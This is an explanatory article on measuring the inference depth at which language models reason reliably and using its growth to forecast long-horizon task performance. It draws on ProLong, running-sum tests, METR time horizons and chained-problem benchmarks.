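# Using inference-depth trends to forecast reliable long-horizon AI reasoning

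## Inference depth, reliability and what the forecast claims

Inference depth is the number of dependent steps on the longest path from the given premises to a conclusion. Researchers use it to grade the difficulty of reasoning problems for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They generate puzzles that need two, ten or twenty steps and record the depth at which a model's answers become unreliable. A forecaster may want to use the growth of that depth over successive models to predict how long a task a future model could complete unsupervised. That prediction requires a little arithmetic and several terms that people often confuse.

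### A four-step deduction

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, give the example of a company's policy on access to its computer systems. A version in plain English has four rules:

1. Anyone who has confirmed their identity has passed the background check.
2. Anyone who has passed the background check counts as verified.
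3. A verified person has approval for any authorised system.
4. A person who has approval for a system, and who has security training, may use that system.

Alice has confirmed her identity and has security training, and the HR portal is an authorised system. May she use the portal?

She may, and proving it takes four steps. Her confirmed identity establishes the background check, the background check makes her verified, verification gives her approval for the portal, and approval together with her training gives her access. The inference depth is four because each step uses the result of the one before, so the steps must be done one at a time and in this order.

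Proof size is the total number of inferences across all branches of the proof. In Alice's case it is also four, because her training and the portal's status are given as facts. Suppose the company replaces those two facts with rules: anyone who has passed the security quiz has security training, and any system that has passed an audit is authorised. Alice has passed the quiz and the portal has passed its audit. The proof now contains six inferences, but the longest path through it still has four. A colleague could work out the two extra inferences separately, at any time before the steps that use them.

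The number of inferences in a proof can grow much faster than its depth. If every rule had two premises, and each premise above the bottom level needed a rule of its own, a proof of depth D would contain 2^D − 1 inferences, which is 15 at depth 4 and 1,023 at depth 10. Proofs in ProLong, the test set that Al-Negheimish and colleagues built, branch less than that. ProLong consists of logic programs in Prolog, a programming language for stating facts and rules, and every rule in a program is used in the proof. The median program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,420 at depth 22, so the number of rules grows about 270 times while depth grows five and a half times. A claim that a model reasons to depth 20 could therefore mean twenty inferences or nearly two thousand.

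Execution length, a different quantity again, is the number of steps of a known procedure that a model carries out before its success rate falls below a stated level. To answer the question about Alice, a model has to find the right rules as well as apply them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call finding the rules "planning" and applying them "execution", and they designed a test that needs only execution. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the running total. GPT-5 could handle lists of 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy.

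That number looks very different from the ProLong results. GPT-5.5, the best of eight models released between February and April 2026, fell to 67% accuracy at depth 20 on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. But the median ProLong program at depth 20 has 1,820 rules, so the two tests require a similar number of inferences. They differ in too many other ways for a finer comparison, but the example shows why an execution length shouldn't be compared directly with a depth, which is measured in different units.

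### Why the success rate matters

Reliable depth is the greatest inference depth at which a model still meets a stated success rate, and it means little without that rate. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested four models with publicly available weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models) and report average accuracies of 99.1% at depth 2, 97.8% at depth 4, 89.5% at depth 6, 84.3% at depth 8 and 69.8% at depth 10. On those figures, reliable depth is 2 if the required success rate is 99%, 4 if it is 95%, and 8 if it is 80%. A rate of 80% may be enough for someone who will check every answer, but probably not for someone who plans to leave the system alone.

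A simple model makes the relation explicit. Suppose a language model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error. It then completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length it can reach:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues state this as a proposition, under the same two assumptions. It gives these approximate lengths:

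| Success per step (p) | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In each column, a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the reachable length about ten times greater. In each row, the 50% length is about 3 times the 80% length and 69 times the 99% length, whatever p is. If the simple model held, a forecaster would find the same growth rate at every success rate, but would still overestimate the reachable length by a factor of 69 if they mistook the 50% length for the 99% length.

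Small gains in per-step accuracy also matter more than they appear to. A model with p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and one with p = 0.995 has the same chance of completing about twice as many. A single-step test would show a gain of roughly half a percentage point, which looks like stagnation. Sinha and colleagues conclude optimistically that short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks, though in 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue that models of this kind were doomed.

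The formula counts every inference the model carries out, so for a branching proof it depends on the size of the whole proof. At p = 0.99, a model has an even chance of completing an unbranched chain of about 69 inferences. If every rule has two premises that each need a rule, the same model can reach only depth 6 at roughly those odds, because a proof of depth 6 contains 63 inferences and one of depth 7 contains 127. Raising p to 0.999 makes the chain about ten times longer but takes the branching proof only from depth 6 to depth 9. So a depth trend from one family of puzzles may not carry over to another, even if the model's accuracy per step is the same on both.

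Constant p is a simplification, and the evidence departs from it in both directions. It assumes a constant hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given success so far. When Sinha and colleagues had models answer directly, one word per turn, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of an unbroken run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant p would have to be about 0.955 to produce that, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect start. Accuracy per step was dropping as the run went on, partly because of the model's own earlier errors. When the researchers planted more errors in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 got worse. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

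*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests how well models check finished proofs. If models had a fixed, independent chance of checking each step correctly, their accuracy would decay exponentially with the length of the proof. Instead, it held steady or declined more slowly. The exponential formula is best used as a baseline for judging whether a given model becomes less reliable over a long task or recovers from its errors.

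### Reasoning alone and reasoning with tools

All these measurements depend on what the model is allowed to use. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Within-context reasoning takes place in a single context (the text the model can take into account at once), with no code execution, solver, outside memory or second model. Even a long chain of thought counts as within-context reasoning if it fits in that context.

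Offloading means having a program, solver or proof checker carry out the deduction instead. Alice's case is easy to offload, since the policy translates line by line into Prolog and a standard interpreter can then answer the query. Decomposition means splitting a long task into subtasks that separate model calls handle with small contexts. One call might determine whether Alice is verified, and another whether the portal is authorised.

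An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

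The literature doesn't always use "horizon" to mean a length of time. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the number of sequential inference steps before the final answer, and Sinha and colleagues use "horizon length" for the number of steps a model can execute.

### Three claims in one forecast

A forecast that runs from depth to unattended work makes three claims:

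1. Reliable depth has grown predictably from one model generation to the next, and will go on doing so.
2. Depth tracks the length of real tasks.
3. Tools, memory and checking do not make the within-context limit irrelevant.

The forecast's three claims can fail separately. Reliable depth might double every year, as the trend predicts, while agents got no better at real projects for reasons unrelated to long deductions. Agents might also keep improving after depth stalled, because they handed every long deduction to a solver. If a forecaster gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole forecast has only about a one-in-three chance of holding.

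Training experiments give some support to the claim of steady growth. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward, to train models on synthetic logic puzzles of increasing depth. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy rose as a power of depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for puzzles with only "if-then" rules and 2.60 for puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". With the larger exponent, doubling the depth requires about six times as many training steps, but training kept working at every depth they tried. The experiments are weaker evidence about how fast depth will grow over time, because growth between commercial releases also depends on what developers choose to train for. A developer who trained on these puzzles would raise the score without necessarily improving much else.

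A link between inference depth and real tasks is plausible. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, attributes agents' failures more to difficulty stringing together long sequences of actions than to a lack of skill at single steps. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Inference depth excludes parallel branches for much the same reason. This resemblance suggests that the two measures are related, but it is far from enough to convert one into the other.

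There are also reasons to doubt it. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their own test "necessary, but not sufficient" for long real-world tasks, which have many possible actions and may have several correct plans. Human working time is also an uneven scale for measuring how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, and then climbs. Some failures do not look like a lack of inference depth. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful.

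The ProLong results could be taken to mean that the within-context limit hardly matters when tools are available. The interpreter SWI-Prolog solves even the largest ProLong programs in about half a second, whereas the best language model already gets about a third of its answers wrong at depth 20. Once a problem is written as formal rules, there is little reason to have a language model work through it in prose. Sinha and colleagues reply that much reasoning is too fuzzy to implement as a tool, and that calling the right tools in the right order also takes reliable execution. Both points seem right, and how much real work tools can take over is an empirical question. It is especially important when comparing inference depth with task horizon, because METR's agents have tools and depth tests usually forbid them.

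### Why anyone wants such a forecast

Given three ways to fail, a forecaster might prefer to measure long tasks directly, but Wang and colleagues point out that good mathematics and coding problems are expensive to curate and offer little control over the number of steps they need. Their generator starts from a conclusion and works backwards, adding premises until the proof has the intended depth. It then spoils one premise in each of several rival proofs, so that only one candidate answer can be derived. The right answer is known in advance, so no person has to grade the reply, and fresh problems cannot have leaked into the training data. If models master problems of one depth, the researchers can generate deeper ones.

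METR's procedure is far more laborious. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each new model then attempts every task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all, and the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR does not measure every release. In May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the post presenting that update, still describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

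The human times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR's analysis disregards failed human attempts and relies on rough estimates where no human succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the task horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The difference in effort between measuring task horizons and measuring inference depth is greatest at high success rates. METR does not publish a 99% task horizon because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A puzzle generator can produce as many shallow problems as an estimate of inference depth requires.

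## Measuring how deep a model can reason reliably

To measure reliable depth, a researcher gives a model the same kind of problem at greater and greater depths, under fixed conditions, and finds where its success rate drops below the chosen level. The work goes in this order:

1. Generate problems at controlled depths.
2. Balance the answers, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same one.
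3. Fix the output cap and the reasoning effort. The cap limits how much a model may write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The effort setting controls how long it reasons before answering.
4. Bar tools.
5. Test enough problems at each depth.
6. Correct the accuracies for guessing.
7. Read off the depth at which the corrected accuracy crosses the chosen success rate.

ProLong, the set of Prolog problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues built, is the most useful example to follow through these steps because it gets some things right and some of its numbers need careful interpretation.

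### How ProLong works

ProLong's generator starts from a query that should be provable and a target depth N. It writes a rule whose conclusion matches the query, then treats each premise of that rule as a new query. One premise gets depth N − 1, so at least one path has the intended depth, and the others get a random depth between 0 and N − 1. A premise with depth 0 becomes a fact. Most rules have about two premises. Each conclusion has only one rule that leads to it, and no rule refers back to itself, so a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack. Finally, the generator shuffles all the rules and facts.

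Every program comes with two queries, one provable and one not. The generator makes the unprovable one by copying the facts for a different pair of objects and changing one fact. In the access policy described earlier, Bob might have the same record as Alice, except that his security training is listed under another person's name. The same rules then prove that Alice may use the portal, but not that Bob may. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%.

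Each even depth from 0 to 22 has 100 programs and 200 queries, for a total of 1,200 programs and 2,400 queries. The median problem length grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and five open-weight models (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models). They set reasoning effort to "high" where available and capped output at 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. They prompted the models to reason step by step and then answer 1 for provable or 0 for unprovable. They don't report whether they switched tools off. A model with a Prolog interpreter would have had little trouble, so the failures suggest that no model used one, but anyone who repeats the test should report whether tools were on.

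### What happened as depth grew

All eight models were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and then declined to 67% at depth 20.

Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave that answer to the great majority of queries. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered "unprovable" for 91 of the 100 unprovable queries, but it gave the same answer for 97 of the 100 provable ones. It therefore got at most 94 of the 200 queries right, slightly worse than random guessing.

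Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret the bias as models effectively giving up when the proof gets too long. Overlooked facts could also explain it. A proof needs every link, so a model that overlooks any one fact will conclude that the query is unprovable, and the more facts there are, the more likely it is to overlook one. GPT-5.5's mistakes on provable queries fit this explanation, because it starts reasoning correctly and then wrongly states that a fact is missing.

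The length of the replies supports the first explanation, at least for the deepest problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe as efficient. But a proof at depth 22 typically uses more than 2,400 rules, so 20,000 tokens allow about eight tokens per rule. That is barely enough to write each rule once, so these models can't have been writing out full proofs.

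Correct answers often lacked sound reasoning. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable queries, but it identified the planted missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 cases it named a provable fact as the missing one, in 15 its argument was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the missing fact in only 11% of its correct rejections.

These counts are approximate because OpenAI publishes only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 itself to classify the explanations, checking a tenth by hand. *LogicGraph* (2026), another logic benchmark, found that language models used as judges reject valid reasoning that skips steps and accept invalid steps. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by the judge's errors. *HOLogicBench* (2026) found a similar gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 55% of cases correctly, but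 its derivations scored only 24.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its steps were right with how many of the required steps it included. GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.2% on answers and 22.9 on derivations.

A stricter test would grade the proof, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* does with a program that checks each proof and locates the first substantive error. It limits its problems to a few pages so that running out of space can't explain a failure, and a full proof of a depth-20 ProLong query would exceed that limit. An easier fix for ProLong would be to ask a model that answers "unprovable" to name the missing fact. The generator already records that fact, and a guess would almost never be correct.

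### From accuracy to reliable depth

With two possible answers, a model that knows nothing scores 50%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, gives the general correction for a question with K options: subtract the chance score, 1/K, and divide by 1 − 1/K. For two options this becomes

corrected score = 2 × accuracy − 1

If a model can settle a share k of the queries and guesses on the rest, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/2, and solving for k gives the formula. This holds even if the model's guesses lean towards "unprovable", because on a balanced test it gains on the unprovable queries what it loses on the provable ones.

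The formula also works if the model never guesses but overlooks facts. Suppose it completes a proof with probability k and otherwise reports that something is missing. It then correctly answers a fraction k of the provable queries and practically all of the unprovable ones, so its average accuracy is (1 + k)/2 and the formula again returns k. The correction therefore still works despite the bias that ProLong found, provided the two kinds of query are equally common.

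The right-hand column below applies the correction to the average accuracies already quoted for four open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models:

| Depth | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 97.75% | 95.5% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 84.25% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 69.75% | 39.5% |

The corrected score falls from 68.5% at depth 8 to 39.5% at depth 10. For a 50% threshold, linear interpolation gives a reliable depth of 8 + 2 × (18.5 / 29), or about 9.3. For an 80% threshold, which the score crosses between depths 4 and 6, it gives 4 + 2 × (15.5 / 16.5), or about 5.9.

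The correction makes a large difference, since the same calculation without it would put the 80% depth at about 8.6. There is no 99% depth, because the corrected score is below 99% even at depth 0, where the program usually contains only two facts. Seven of the 800 answers at that depth were wrong, and a single weak model could account for all of them.

The 9.3 and 5.9 come from the average of four models, one of which (Qwen3.5-4B) is far smaller than the others, and that average curve may not match any individual model's. Al-Negheimish and colleagues have released every model's answers, so a forecaster can and should repeat the calculation for each model. The same correction lowers GPT-5.5's accuracy at depth 20 from 67% to 34%. Its 50% reliable depth is therefore below 20, and probably above 16, where its accuracy was still high.

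With 200 queries, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which the correction doubles to 6.5. For a single model with the curve in the table, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.6 of a step either side of the 50% depth, and about a full step either side of the 80% depth, where the curve is flatter. Two models whose reliable depths differ by half a step could therefore easily be equally good. Four times as many queries would halve these margins, but estimating depths at much higher success rates requires far larger samples.

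*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, keeps negative corrected scores instead of rounding them up to zero, so that worse-than-chance performance stays visible in the average. This is the better practice because a model that is guessing will score below zero about half the time by luck, and raising only those scores to zero would make guessing look like a small amount of skill.

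### Depth or length?

Deeper ProLong problems are also longer (depth and context length have a correlation of 0.97), which makes it very hard to tell which of the two causes the models to fail. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a regression to the four open models' results, almost all of the estimated effect was from length (a coefficient of −1.48, against −0.15 for depth, which was not statistically significant). They give this result little weight because, when two factors are so closely correlated, a small amount of noise can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

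So they ran a second experiment, in which they generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. In the access policy, this would be like asking whether Alice is verified instead of whether she may use the portal. The depth of the query varied from 0 to 10 while the program, with a median length of 2,604 tokens, stayed the same. This removed the correlation between depth and length, and both now had a clear effect. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 0.54 for length and 0.36 for depth.

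On depth-0 queries, which only require finding a fact, the four models scored 99.1% with the original short programs and 85.5% with the long shared ones. The additional text lowered accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points. From there, accuracy dropped another 17 points as depth rose to 10.

This changes the estimate of reliable depth. After correction for guessing, the shared-program results put the 50% depth at about 7.7 instead of 9.3, though the curve is so flat there that sampling error could move the figure by several steps. There is no longer an 80% depth, because the corrected score is 71% even at depth 0. A reliable depth is therefore hard to use unless the length of the problems is also given.

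The second experiment doesn't fully isolate the effects of depth and length. Deeper queries still use more of the program's rules, so the apparent effect of depth is partly an effect of proof size. Shallow queries come with many rules they don't need, so the apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of distraction. The experiment also stopped at depth 10 and left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's decline at depth 20 occurred on programs of about 46,000 tokens, and nobody has shown how much of it is due to depth.

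Evidence from more natural material also suggests that depth lowers scores independently of length. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens from 17 existing sources. Depth and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). The paper also measured how much of the document each question needed, which ProLong's second experiment could not separate from depth. Across four models, moving from the lower quarter of a task's questions by depth to the upper quarter lowered the score by 1.6 points, and the equivalent change in length lowered it by 1.7. In the nine tasks where depth varied enough for a proper comparison, the drops were 3.0 points for depth and 2.1 for length.

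These effects are small, and the study is observational. Over a third of the questions need only one step, so the study provides little evidence about depth 10 or 20. A language model assigned the depths, and a second model agreed exactly on only 66% of the questions. Labeling errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so depth may matter somewhat more than Qin and colleagues found.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a much larger effect in coding tasks where an agent must make several repairs that depend on one another. Most of the growth in context length came by depth 4, but scores kept falling after that. Among runs with prompts of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the average score fell by 58 points between depth 1 and depth 8. It fell by 55 points at 80,000 to 120,000 tokens and by 32 points at 120,000 to 200,000. These agents use tools over many turns, so the result doesn't transfer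 directly to ProLong, but length alone doesn't easily explain it.

The cleanest design would use unbranched chains, so that proof size equals depth, and pad every problem to the same length. The padding should be obviously irrelevant, so that a model does not need to search it for premises. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) puts 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of each problem for this reason.

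### Other ways a measurement goes wrong

An output cap can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training reasoning models, the usual mistake is to copy a cap from a test of models that answer immediately. The reasoning model is still working when it hits the cap, so the attempt scores zero even though the model hasn't given a wrong answer. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a cap of 512 tokens cut off 3% of replies, and doubling it raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. Tighter caps can lower scores much more. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2, at half its normal token budget, scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 53% with no written reasoning.

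In ProLong this problem mainly affects the Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. Their missing answers also distort the correction for guessing. Suppose a model settles 80% of the queries it finishes and guesses on the other 20%, but a fifth of its runs hit the token cap and count as wrong. Its accuracy will be 72% and its corrected score 44%, although it settled 64% of all the queries. The corrected score is too low because the formula deducts for lucky guesses even on unfinished runs, where the model made no guess. Counting each unfinished run as half right before applying the formula gives the correct 64%. ProLong's published averages appear to count unfinished runs as wrong, so the estimates of 9.3 and 5.9 may be somewhat low.

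Raising the token limit doesn't always help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled it from 32,000 to 64,000 for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the share of truncated replies hardly changed because most replies that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better, either. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark, the two most accurate of seven models typically used less than half as many tokens as GLM-5.3, which reasoned longest. It makes sense to report the share of unfinished runs at each depth next to the accuracy, since someone who needs an answer will care about those runs whatever the reason for them.

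How researchers handle missing or malformed answers can raise or lower scores. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, found that one small model scored below chance on yes-or-no questions because it often got the answer format wrong. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, retried failed calls up to five times and, if they still failed, recorded the answer as 0, which counts as correct whenever the query can't be derived.

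Two-answer tests also need a definition of depth for queries that have no proof. ProLong gives both the provable and the unprovable query the depth of their program. But a single missing fact is enough to make a query unprovable, and that fact may be only a step or two from the query. On depth-22 programs, the standard interpreter's search takes a median of 16,812 steps for a provable query and 6,184 for an unprovable one, so the unprovable half of the test is probably easier. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) instead works forwards from the facts and defines the depth of an unprovable query as the number of rounds of inference before nothing new follows. It includes equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries at each depth, because otherwise a model could use depth as a clue to the answer.

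Liu and colleagues have another solution. One of their two tests gives a chain of price comparisons between restaurant dishes and asks for the price of one dish. The answer is a whole number, or "Unknown" if they have removed a link, and they can choose how far from the question the missing link lies. A price is very hard to guess, and on answerable questions the accuracy of three small models fell to nearly zero beyond depth 6. On their yes-or-no test, the accuracy of the two models that could follow the format gradually fell towards 50% by depth 8, which is much harder to tell apart from partial success.

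Distractors are premises that the proof doesn't use. ProLong's main test includes no unnecessary rules, which simplifies measurement but is unlike most real documents. Liu and colleagues varied depth and distractors separately and found that their models were much more sensitive to depth. Those models had at most 3 billion parameters and were close to guessing on the harder problems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

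Wording can matter more than depth. Roy and colleagues tested problems of depth 0 to 11 in two versions, one in ordinary words, such as "Batman is kind", and one with the words replaced by strings of random characters. The logic was equivalent, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on the first version and about 65% on the second. GPT-5 scored 100% on both. ProLong states its problems in Prolog instead of English, partly so that a model can't rely on prior assumptions about the world. This is a good reason, but a model might reach a different depth on the same problems in English, and the difference could be large for a weaker model.

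### Models without a measurement

ProLong tested no Google models and no model released after April 2026. It has no results for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, the two models that did best on HyperLogic, or for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. HyperLogic's results can't replace the missing ones because it doesn't grade its problems by the same measure of depth. Qin and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on questions too shallow to show where either becomes unreliable. ProLong's problems have been released, so someone could still run them on the current models.

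## Comparing reliable depth across model generations

The best evidence that reliable depth has grown would come from running the same test, with the same problems and settings, on each new generation of models. But most published evidence consists of one-off measurements on different tasks, and the tests that researchers have repeated across generations mostly measure accuracy instead of depth.

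The earliest tests were shallow. RuleTaker (2020) introduced the basic format, in which a model reads facts and rules and judges whether a statement follows from them. ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023) used proofs of up to five steps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that models of that period struggled as proofs got deeper, even within this range. On ProLong, four open-weight models from 2026 averaged 97.8% at depth 4. ProLong's problems differ from those in the earlier tests, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

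### The running-sum test

Sinha and colleagues found much larger differences between models on their running-sum task, in which a model looks up each word's number in a dictionary and adds it to a total. The prompt supplies both the dictionary and the words to look up, so a model can't fail through ignorance or bad planning. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the list "apple, river, apple" gives running totals of 12, −18 and −6.

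They ran the task in two versions. The first used one word per turn and no written reasoning. Qwen3-32B did best among seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but its accuracy still fell below 50% within 15 turns. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger models lasted for significantly more turns. The gains from size did not seem to be levelling off, though Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because neither family had more than four sizes.

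In the second version, the model got the whole list at once and gave a single total. A binary search found the longest list that it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model got past six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, the version of DeepSeek-V3 that reasons in writing before it answers, passed 100. Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

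The formula for independent errors converts these lengths into error rates. DeepSeek-V3's error rate must have been higher than one in 18 steps. A length of 100 corresponds to about one error in 450 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 to about one in 1,900, and GPT-5's 2,176 to about one in 9,800.

A long running sum doesn't necessarily require many sequential steps, because numbers can be added in any order. A solver could add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing all 2,176 in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory learn to do the additions in parallel, so they repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists generally believe no fixed number of parallel stages can handle. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again made a large difference, which suggests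 that the original result was not specific to addition.

Dividing a fixed number of steps into more or fewer turns also changed accuracy, and the effect differed by model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with an intermediate number of turns.

### Chains of linked problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) tests longer reasoning by linking existing problems together. It replaces a number needed to solve the second problem with the answer to the first, plus or minus a constant. In one example, the first problem is about a token game, and its answer is 809. The second is about a morning walk that takes "the previous answer minus 805" hours, so a model must solve the first problem to work out that the walk takes four hours. A model scores only if it gets every problem in the chain right.

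DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems based on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but only 24.6% of chains of five linked problems. If its chance of solving each problem had stayed the same, it would have completed about 51% of the chains. The links seem to be part of the difficulty, because a 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better on the same number of unlinked problems, though still worse than it would have if its errors were independent.

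The results also depend heavily on which problems are in the chain. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored similarly on single problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions (93.7% and 92.3%). On chains of five, it scored 69.2% with the 2024 problems, close to the 72% that independent errors would predict, but only 29.2% with the 2025 problems, compared with a predicted 67%. Some of this gap may be due to the 2024 problems leaking into the training data, since they had been public for longer. Smaller models in the study sometimes solved the last problem in a chain after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible, and the researchers suspect that the problems were in those models' training data.

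*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) extends the idea to chains that cross subjects. Each problem combines two to thirteen subproblems from areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and data analysis. One subproblem might be an integral whose constants are the answers to others. GPT-5.5, the best of three models, solved 13 of the 30 scored problems (43.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 61%).

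That score is a weak measure of reliable depth. It pools chains of every length, and the models could use tools. Swayne also added subproblems to chains that the models could already solve, so the scores partly reflect how hard he chose to make the test. The scoring script could read an answer in only 50 of the 90 replies. Some prompts replaced every word with a three-letter code, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused several of these. The test set is private and could become useful if someone runs it unchanged on later models.

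### The results by date

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also measured depth when models had to answer without any written reasoning. It tested them on questions that need two or three facts in a row. For example, to give the birth year of a book's author, a model needs to know who wrote the book and when that person was born.

The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. The dates for the running-sum models come from the developers' technical reports or model cards, which can appear after the model's release.

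| Task | Unit | Success rate | Model | Date | Depth or length reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Proof steps | – | – | 2021 | Test stops at 5 |
| PrOntoQA | Proof steps | – | – | 2023 | Test stops at 5 |
| Running sum, direct answer | Additions per reply | 80% | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Under 4 |
| Running sum, written reasoning | Additions per reply | 80% | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Over 100 |
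| Running sum, written reasoning | Additions per reply | 80% | Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 432 |
| Running sum, written reasoning | Additions per reply | 80% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 120 |
| Running sum, written reasoning | Additions per reply | 80% | Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | 384 |
| Running sum, written reasoning | Additions per reply | 80% | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2,176 |
| Running sum, one word per turn, direct answer | Turns | 50% | Qwen3-32B | May 2025 | Under 15 |
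| Linked AIME 2025 problems | Whole problems | 50% | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Between 1 and 5 |
| Linked facts, direct answer | Facts in a row | 50% | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Under 2 |
| Linked facts, direct answer | Facts in a row | 50% | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 2 |
| ProLong | Proof depth | 50%, corrected for guessing | GPT-5.5 | Early 2026 | About 16 to 20 |
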